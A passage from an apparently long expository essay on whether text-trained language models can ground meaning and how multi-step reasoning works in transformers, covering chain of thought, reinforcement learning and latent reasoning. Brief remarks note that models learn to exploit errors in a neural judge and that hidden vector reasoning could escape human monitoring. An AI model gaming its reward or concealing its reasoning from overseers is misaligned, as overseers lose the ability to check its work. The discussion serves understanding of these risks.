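Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, challenges the broader claim that only a being that has or once had senses can think. He imagines a "pure thinker" with no senses and no mental imagery. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a being without contradiction, and Chalmers argues that we should accept it as possible unless someone gives a specific reason why it isn't.

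Chalmers considers several possible reasons. Some psychologists hold that every concept consists partly of sensory imagery, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Other theories tie thought to the thinker's surroundings, tools or body. He thinks the evidence supports each theory for some thoughts but not for all.

A pure thinker could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness, or know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about Barack Obama as a particular person, because nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers argues that language would solve this last problem, because a thinker that read enough sentences about Obama could think about him, as we think about people we know only from newspapers. But language would give it only a partial concept of red. Chalmers compares it to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour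 but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room.

The argument shows only that thought without senses is possible in principle, not that training on text produces it. Chalmers does not claim that language models think, and he considers it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never learn to think.

Chalmers makes a testable prediction that a text-only model given all of a multimodal model's image data as text should do equally well on questions posed in words, if both models are powerful enough and similar in size and design. His example shows that "text alone" is ambiguous, because text can carry visual information. A model that reads an ARC-AGI grid as rows of integers uses text in this way, and Chalmers is tentatively inclined to count that kind of processing as a sort of sensing.

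### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that researchers call grounding, including links from words to sensory images, to other words and to a database of facts. They argue that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, solves Harnad's problem. Connecting the word "dog" to a picture of a dog links one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. Adding cameras to a language model is therefore not enough to ground it.

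They take two conditions for reference from the philosophy of mind. The first is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke does about fire. The second is a history of learning or selection that gives an internal state a function, so that the state can be wrong. Neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges meet both conditions.

Text-only models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training data. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we learned the term from others, in a chain that leads back to people who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such chains.

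The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining trains a model to match text, which it can do perfectly even when the text is false. But developers later have people rank the model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, and train it towards the answers people prefer. An answer that doesn't fit the world then counts as a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only model can refer to things, and that neither multimodality nor a body is necessary.

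This second step is weaker because people who rank answers usually can't check them against the world, so a model may learn to say what those people believe. Training on computer code has a firmer basis, because a program either runs or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

Even if the argument succeeds, the model is connected to the world through people who could see and touch it. A system might be general without perceiving anything itself, but only because those people had already perceived the world.

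### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, argues that text contains too little information. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) estimated the visual data that reaches a child in the first four years. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in that time, and 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes per second:

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

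In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun estimated that a language model at the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text, yet a young child has taken in about 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world. He thinks intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though that reality could be simulated.

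The figure for the optic nerve is probably too high. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of roughly 10 million bits per second for a human eye, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Two eyes would then deliver 2.5 million bytes per second instead of 20 million, which reduces the child's total to about seven times the text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* makes a similar correction and adds that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower. By 2026, LeCun's own comparison had become more modest. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and a four-year-old's visual input at about the same.

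Most of that input is redundant, because a room looks nearly the same from one moment to the next and both eyes see much the same scene. If Landauer was right that an adult retains about a billion bits, that is roughly a millionth of what the eyes take in by the age of four, even at the lower rate. Writers have already condensed what they put into text, as Lex Fridman objected in the interview.

LeCun accepts that video is redundant but says it contains a lot of information about how the world works. This is a fair reply, because a system that learns by prediction depends on redundancy. A stream without any would be noise, and the system could learn nothing from it. In video of a ball rolling behind a sofa, by contrast, the ball's return on the other side is predictable, but only to someone who has learned that objects persist.

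Blind children are a more serious problem for the argument from volume. Xie and Alanwar cite 1980s estimates of about a million bits per second for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. Over 16,000 hours, these rates add up to about 9 × 10¹² bytes, less than half the text in LeCun's original comparison. The estimates are rough, but by this measure a blind four-year-old has received less data than a language model and still knows that dropped cups fall. If the senses give children an advantage, it must come from the kind of data the senses provide or from how children learn from it.

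Perception may make learning more efficient without being necessary. Frank (2023) discusses possible reasons why children need so much less language than models, including that children can connect words to outside experience and take part in the conversations they learn from. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) offers at least weak support for the first reason. It reports that adding images helped models learn words when text was scarce, but the benefit largely disappeared as the amount of text grew. The experiments used still images and only three training methods, so they may understate what a child gains from watching things move.

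### The embodiment objection

Some critics think that adding images would not help much either, because a mind needs a body that acts. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues this in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). He defines a general system as one that must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. He argues that such problems can't be fully written down as symbols. Sweeping a floor, for example, can't be done with pen and paper, though two people can play a whole game of Othello that way.

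Researchers trained a network on lists of legal Othello moves and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal states. Many people took this as evidence that predicting text also builds a model of the world. Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, which no description can do for a real place such as a kitchen. The network had also learned rules of thumb that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty if it had not been played before a certain other square.

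He objects that developers of multimodal models usually train a separate network for each modality and then join them, which forces the links between modalities into too simple a form. A picture can have many correct captions, at different levels of detail, and many movements can carry out the same instruction. He would prefer a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, moving and handling objects, so that specialised processing emerges from interaction with an environment. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, also argue that AGI must come from integrated perception, embodiment and grounded reasoning. They give the example of a child who learns to catch a ball by moving through space.

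Experiments by Xie and Alanwar show that a system can have two modalities without combining them well. The researchers tested a robot model in scenes where only the spoken or written instruction identified the task, and it followed the instruction in 97 per cent of trials. In other scenes, the layout had always indicated the task during training, so the model had learned to ignore language there. When they changed the instruction in those scenes, the model never followed it, while a second design did so 28 per cent of the time.

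Spiegel's criticism applies best to models that join separately trained networks. Early-fusion models already do part of what he recommends. His examples are also becoming less reliable, since GPT-6.2 Astra has tied a knot in a rope with robot arms, though language models still fail at most household chores. His conclusion about AGI depends on including physical skill in the definition. Someone who excludes it, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, can accept his points about sweeping floors and still think that a disembodied system could be general.

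### What blind people know about sight

Philosophers have long asked what a person born blind could know about colour. The cognitive scientist Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested this in several studies.

In a study published in 2019, 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people judged how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and verbs of giving off light, such as "shimmer", the researchers could not distinguish the two groups' answers. Both groups separated "peek" from "stare" by how long and how intensely someone looks.

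For another study that year, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind and 55 sighted people about the appearance of animals. Participants ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour. Sighted participants found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions.

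The pattern of errors suggests that they infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. For example, they may infer that a bat has a mammal's fur and a bird's shape. Such inferences work less well for colour, because you can't work out that a polar bear is white from the rest of its body unless you think of the snow.

In 2021 Bedny's team found the same strength in reasoning about colour itself. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, probably share a colour and that two cars may not, and they gave similar explanations for why. So people who have never seen colour can understand what it is for and what causes it, even if they don't know the colours of some things.

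These results are strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't need vision, and that language and inference can supply much of what vision would have taught. They don't show that general intelligence is possible without any senses, because blind people can still feel the shape of a cup and hear a car approach, and they can use those experiences to interpret words about sight.

Deaf-blind people come closer to the case of learning from text alone. Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight, hearing, sense of smell and most of her sense of taste to scarlet fever at age two. She learned English through touch, starting with raised letters attached to everyday objects. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, earned a university degree and wrote books. Thomas Cutsforth, a blind psychologist, complained in the 1930s that her writing used visual language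 with no experience behind it, much as critics now say of language models. Bedny's results with verbs suggest that Cutsforth underestimated what such words can mean to a blind person.

But Keller understood her first word when her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other, which is the kind of grounding Harnad asks for. Chalmers also notes that she was not deaf-blind from birth. Lives like hers show that a rich intellect can develop without sight or hearing after infancy, but they are not evidence about a mind without touch, smell, taste or any sense of its own body, and nobody knows of such a person.

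The embodiment objection has also been tested in people. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. The participants recognised and interpreted hand movements as well as anyone else did, though they could never have made those movements themselves. Understanding an action therefore doesn't require having performed it, but performing it may be a different matter. The participants also had bodies, which they used for many other things.

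### What text-trained models know about the senses

A language model trained only on text has no touch or hearing, so it can be used, as no human can, to test whether general intelligence requires more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-only model, a few colour names with numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue that make up each colour on a screen. GPT-3 could then give roughly correct numbers for other colour names. It could do this only if it had already learned from text how the colours relate to one another.

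Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to six kinds of sensory judgement. They took existing data on how similar people find pairs of colours, tones, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute on the same note). They asked GPT models to rate the same pairs from written descriptions, such as a tone's frequency or the code web designers use for a colour.

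All six sets of ratings correlated with the human ones. The best correlations were about 0.9 for pitch and loudness and above 0.8 for colour, but only about 0.4 to 0.6 for consonants, taste and timbre. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red although their wavelengths are far apart, and the human tendency to hear notes an octave apart as similar. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but this didn't reliably give it an advantage in judging colours. It did about as well from colour codes as from the colours themselves.

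Text therefore carries a good deal of information about how things look and sound to people. Some of it may come from textbooks, which routinely cover the colour wheel and the octave, and a model given frequencies in hertz can rank tones by pitch from the numbers alone. The weaker results for taste and timbre, which people find hard to put into numbers or words, fit this explanation.

Language models also do well with colour, the feature on which blind people disagreed most with sighted people. This may be because they learn from so much text. A fact that a blind person never happens to hear will appear thousands of times on the internet.

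In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues found clearer gaps. They compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings that thousands of people had given for two earlier projects. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others recorded how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each sense, or through actions of the hand, foot or mouth.

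The models resembled people most closely on the non-sensory ratings, less closely on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. Models trained on images were closer to people than text-only models were, especially on visual ratings. If the image-trained models were better overall, that could explain some of their advantage, but it would not obviously explain why the advantage was larger on visual ratings.

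This is the best evidence here that text leaves something out, and it fits Chalmers's prediction that a thinker without senses would lack full concepts of colours and bodily actions. It is weaker evidence that general intelligence needs perception, because Xu and colleagues measured how closely a model's concepts resemble an average person's, and someone born blind or without arms would also differ from the average on some of these ratings. A model that misjudges how much "dancing" involves the feet may still be competent at related tasks, such as planning a ballet season.

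### Whether text and images lead to the same model of the world

If text and images both reflect one world, networks trained on either might organise that world in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. They reason that certain things occur together in the world, and therefore in both photographs and sentences. Two large enough networks that learn these patterns, one from photographs and the other from sentences, should therefore come to treat the same things as similar.

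They tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a separately trained language model did the same for each caption. For every item i, they found the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions and counted how many belonged to the same items:

$$m_i = \frac{|\,\text{neighbours}_{\text{image}}(i) \cap \text{neighbours}_{\text{text}}(i)\,|}{10}$$

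Two unrelated models would average about 0.01, because each item has ten neighbours among the 1,023 others. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The best pairs reached about 0.16, which is sixteen times chance but still means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference. They also accepted that some information belongs to one modality, such as what a total eclipse is like, which a caption can't convey, or a belief in free speech, which a picture can't state.

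Two studies in 2025 supported the hypothesis in a limited form. Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried to match images to words without captioned examples, using only the distances among the images and among the words. They did much better than chance with small sets of categories. Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung told text-only language models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. Telling the models to see brought their internal vectors closer to those of vision models, and telling them to hear had the same effect with sound models. The models evidently contained sensory information that they didn't use by default.

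Tests in 2026 were less favourable. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that common measures of similarity rise with network width and depth even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Text and vision models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours depends on using a small set of images. In a set of a thousand, a heron's nearest neighbour may be the only other wading bird, so both models are likely to match the two. In a set of millions, there are many herons, and the models have to represent posture, lighting and background similarly to produce the same match. Agreement fell sharply as the set grew, and newer language models no longer showed the steady improvement that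 Huh and colleagues had reported.

On this evidence, a model trained on text learns which broad kinds of things resemble each other, but misses much of the detail that a photograph contains. That detail matters far more to a surgeon or a plumber than to a lawyer or a number theorist, so a text-only system could still do a very wide range of intellectual work. It would need help from people or other machines whenever the answer depended on something nobody had written down.

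## How multi-step reasoning works in models

Zhao and colleagues treated reasoning as an ability that appears once a language model is large enough. Size helps, but nearly all of these models do a fixed amount of sequential work for each token, and making them larger does little to change that limit. Models get around it by writing down intermediate results, and developers now train them to do so at length.

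### What a model can do in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer sends a vector for each token through a stack of layers, where attention and small networks update it. A model may have 30 layers or 100, but it uses the same number for easy and hard problems. Each layer processes all the tokens in a question at the same time, so a longer question needs more total computation but hardly any more sequential steps.

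*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the sequential steps that Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, takes to produce a token. A step is one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that has to wait for an earlier result. The limit is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Making the model 27 times as large multiplies the limit by only 2.6.

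A model can perform more steps by writing out its reasoning. It feeds each new token back into its first layer, so a chain of 1,000 tokens raises the larger model's limit from about 12,000 steps to about 12 million.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a list of instructions says which two positions to swap. Four swaps look like this:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
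|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C E B D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | E C B D A |

When a model writes out the row after every swap, each step is easy because the new row depends only on the previous row and the next instruction. A list of 1,000 swaps takes longer, but the steps don't get harder.

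A model that has to name the final row immediately must process all the swaps in one pass. It can do this with fewer layers than swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of layers is fixed while the number of rounds grows with the list, so any model that works this way fails on a long enough list.

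A model can solve some multi-step problems without working through the steps in order. For example, it can tell whether a list contains an odd number of swaps by counting them all at once, since their order doesn't matter. With up to four objects, it can even work out the objects' final order from a fixed number of counts, but the mathematics behind this shortcut no longer works with five.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each instruction rearranges all five objects. Models that wrote out their steps solved the task, while those that didn't mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. A third set of models learned to predict the arrangement at every point in the list but could not read their own predictions back in, and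 they still did badly. The written steps therefore did more than give the models extra material to learn from.

### What the proofs assume

The theory describes a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. The gates can output the majority value of their inputs, and their number can grow no faster than some power of the input length. In the class NC¹, each gate has two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the rounds of pairing do in the swapping task. Tracking five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ contained it, the two classes would be the same.

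According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much written intermediate steps help. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where they would help. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track five objects or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states. If it may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve within such a limit. Li and colleagues similarly prove that a transformer writing T steps can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing the output of one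 gate at a time.

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. They also apply to idealised networks. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal slightly change how the network rescales its vectors, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

The claim that models need written steps for this task also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most experts believe it, but experts can be wrong about such conjectures. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which many results about hard problems had assumed since 1999, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later Anthropic proved another long-standing conjecture, about the difficulty of computing certain polynomials. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*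 (2026) that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, so it is unlikely to help separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

One version of the result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Li and colleagues show that a transformer that stores every number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, can't track five objects through an arbitrarily long list in one pass. It can't even tell whether a long enough string of bits has an odd number of ones, because the count needs more bits as the string grows. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites another proof from 2024 that transformers with several layers have limits. That proof also makes no unproven assumptions.

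All of these results apply only to inputs beyond some length, which may be longer than anyone needs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough to track a system with a fixed number of states through 107 inputs, and 80 layers through 440,000. In principle, a large model could therefore follow most realistic lists of swaps in one pass.

In practice, large models do much worse than that. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to follow rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible arrangements. Without writing anything, the models could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The researchers then described the same task in words to Qwen3 models, open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, none scored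 above 3 per cent on even four rearrangements, where guessing would score 1.7 per cent. With a full chain, the largest model scored 62 per cent on four rearrangements and 29 per cent on eight.

He and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theorems, but the theorems are about long inputs, and a model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for four rearrangements. The Qwen3 models' training evidently hadn't taught them to do the task in one pass, so they failed on inputs far shorter than their depth would allow.

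### Prompting models to show their work

At first, researchers got models to reason by changing the prompt. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions in front of each new question, so that the model continued in the same style. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, this raised the score of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same test from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent.

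Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and sometimes did worse than without it. This finding is one source of the idea that reasoning requires a large model. That was true when models learned to reason only by imitating ordinary text, but models with a few billion parameters can now produce long, useful chains of thought after suitable training.

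Wei's team also asked a model to write a row of dots as long as its reasoning would have been, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. Li and colleagues' theory explains why. A dot carries no intermediate result for the next step to build on. Dots do give the model more room for calculations that can run side by side. Models trained to use them can benefit on problems that need such calculations, but not on problems like the one with five objects.

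Training a model on answers that a program can check can teach it better ways to reason, which prompting can't do. It also avoids the need for worked solutions, which developers can't write for every kind of problem.

### Learning from checkable answers

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, but the company said little about how it trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems without worked solutions, producing a model called R1-Zero.

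For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution or, for code, runs tests. It gives a reward for a correct answer, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

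$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drifting too far from an earlier copy.

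If only one of the 16 attempts is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems must therefore be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not always. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, only about one attempt in 1,000 will succeed, and most groups of 16 will contain no success.

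*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a simple problem in which a model must follow a chain of links from a given point to its end. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve this problem for chains of arbitrary length without generating intermediate steps. According to the paper, rewarding just the final answer can teach a transformer to reason, but only with the right training data.

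R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems, with about 16 attempts at each problem, or 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour longer answers. It began to check its results, try other approaches and write "wait" before going back over a step.

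The method gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, including any mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. It also needs problems with checkable answers, which are common in mathematics and programming but not in history or management. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning because models learn to exploit such a judge's errors. R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added some readable examples at the start of training and later a reward for sticking to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance.

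Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave pretrained models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that they solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. The training made good solutions more frequent but added few new ones. Later that year Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer on more varied problems, and it solved some that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Both results are compatible with how reinforcement learning works. It can only reward what a model already does occasionally, but it can make a rare skill reliable, and the model can then build on that skill to reach harder solutions.

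### How far more training helps

Pretraining loss follows a simple law over a very wide range, and researchers would like an equally good one for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fits best, because a pass rate can't keep rising for ever. If C is the compute spent on this stage, the expected score is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

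R₀ is the starting score, A is the highest score this training can reach, Cₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model that starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent and a B of 1, reaches 40 per cent at Cₘᵢ𝒹, 50 per cent at three times that compute and 56 per cent at nine times.

Most training runs stop long before the curve flattens, so it is hard to tell where the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute, but varied more in programming and planning. Forecasts of how much further reinforcement learning can improve models are therefore much less certain than forecasts of loss.

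### Spending more compute on each answer

A trained model can also do better with more inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or write several chains and choose among their answers.

OpenAI's results for o1 show how quickly the second method runs into diminishing returns. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent, while o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and using a trained scoring program to choose the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93. The first 9-point gain took 64 times the compute, and the next 10 points took a further increase of about 16 times. OpenAI also found that when o1 wrote for longer, its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute.

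Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. When a program can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, at least one of 250 independent attempts will succeed 92 per cent of the time. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had an open model attempt real software repairs, and the share it got right at least once rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. Independent attempts would have achieved much more, but some problems are too hard for the model.

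In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues found that longer chains of reasoning made models less accurate on some tasks. For example, irrelevant details in a simple counting question distracted the models.

### Longer thinking or a larger model

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between training a larger model and letting a smaller one write more. The formulas for compute show what the exchange costs. For each parameter, writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. Suppose a model M times as large would train on the same amount of text. For the same total compute, the smaller model can write k times as many tokens for each answer, where

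$$k = M + 3(M-1)\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}$$

D_train is the number of training tokens, and D_use is the number of tokens the larger model would process for its users over its lifetime. If M is 14 and D_use equals D_train, the smaller model can write 53 times as much. If D_use is ten times D_train, it can write only 18 times as much. Long thinking is therefore a good use of compute for a model that answers a few difficult questions, but a poor one for a model that handles billions of easy ones.

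In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave one of Google's PaLM 2 models extra compute to revise its answers or search among possible solutions, and compared it with a model about 14 times as large. On easy and medium problems from a competition mathematics test, the smaller model often did better for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, extra attempts barely helped, and a larger model was a better use of compute.

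Reinforcement learning has since moved this boundary a long way. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 28.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, presumably a far larger model. However, the small model needed a large teacher, and the comparison covers only mathematics. Longer reasoning also cannot recover an obscure fact that a model never stored.

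He and colleagues measured how much reasoning models of different sizes depend on their chains. They let models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish reasoning about competition problems, then replaced the chain with meaningless filler and made the models answer immediately. This lowered every model's score on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, leaving scores of 13 to 33 per cent, with the largest model doing best. The larger models could therefore solve more problems without a chain, but they gained about as much from their chains as the smaller ones. However, all the models had learned to answer after a chain, and they might have done better without one if developers had trained them to answer directly.

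When its reasoning chain was cut off halfway, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 33 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, and the text so far already contained the correct answer to 38 per cent. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain made almost no difference, but shuffling its tokens did as much harm as deleting it. By the end of the chain, the model mostly has to find the answer in what it has written.

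### Reasoning without words

A model can also store intermediate results as numbers instead of words. The Tiny Recursive Model works on its puzzles by repeatedly updating a block of numbers, and researchers have tried similar methods in language models. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta built Coconut, which feeds the vector from the model's last layer back into the first layer without turning it into a token. Picking one token out of 130,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a vector holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it can pass on much more. It might, for example, represent several possible next steps at once.

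Coconut's results were mixed. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it scored 97.0 per cent on a logic test that required planning through a network of statements, against 77.5 for an ordinary chain of thought. On GSM8K it scored 34.1, against 42.9 for chain of thought. One difficulty is that developers can't show a model examples of correct hidden vectors, as they can with written reasoning. Hao and colleagues had to start with written solutions and replace the steps with vectors a few at a time.

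Another approach is to run the same layers several times before producing a token. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat a block of layers as often as the user chooses, and it did better on reasoning tests with more repetitions. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for problems like tracking five objects, the number of repetitions only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, because each repetition can combine results in pairs, while the number of written steps has to grow faster.

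Hidden reasoning still requires sequential work. He and colleagues point out that a fixed number of hidden steps has the same kind of limit as a single pass. Multi-step reasoning therefore requires enough steps that build on one another, but those steps don't have to be in language.

The main argument against hidden reasoning is about safety. With ordinary transformers, people can read the intermediate text and have some chance of noticing a bad plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if vectors replace the text and nobody can interpret them, the amount of hidden sequential work grows with the length of the chain instead of being limited to a single pass through the model. They suggest that developers may want to avoid such designs, though they leave open whether people could learn to read the vectors.

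### Reasoning with tools and images

A model can also hand some of the steps to another program. To track five objects through a million swaps, it only needs to write a few lines of code, run them and read the result, because the computer does the sequential work reliably. Luyu Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 how much this helps with arithmetic. They had OpenAI's Codex write a short program for each GSM8K problem. This approach solved 72 per cent of the problems, against 57 per cent for the larger PaLM with a written chain of thought.

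Reasoning models go further by deciding, as they reason, when to use a tool, and then continuing from its output. In 2025, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to do this. On that year's AIME, o4-mini scored 92.7 per cent without tools and 99.5 per cent when it could run code. This gain exaggerates how much running code helps with mathematics in general, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can sometimes find it by trying all the possibilities.

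The same two models could also work on pictures as they reasoned. They could crop, enlarge or rotate a photograph, then take in the result as a new image. Detailed images use many tokens, and this method lets a model process the whole picture coarsely and use most of its tokens on the part that matters. Yushi Hu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o tools for drawing on images, so that it could, for example, add a line to a geometry diagram. Its results improved by an average of 12.7 per cent on mathematical tasks and 8.6 per cent on visual ones.

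Some mistakes remain even with multi-step reasoning. If a model can't follow one line through a tangle of lines in a picture, enlarging the picture may help, but reasoning about it in words usually won't, because every later step starts from the same misreading.

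## Whether reasoning makes a system general

People use the same ability to plan a journey, settle an argument and prove a theorem. If reasoning in machines works the same way, a model trained to reason about one kind of problem should get better at many others. Reasoning models have improved a lot since 2024, so there is now plenty of evidence to test this.

### Two years of ARC-AGI scores

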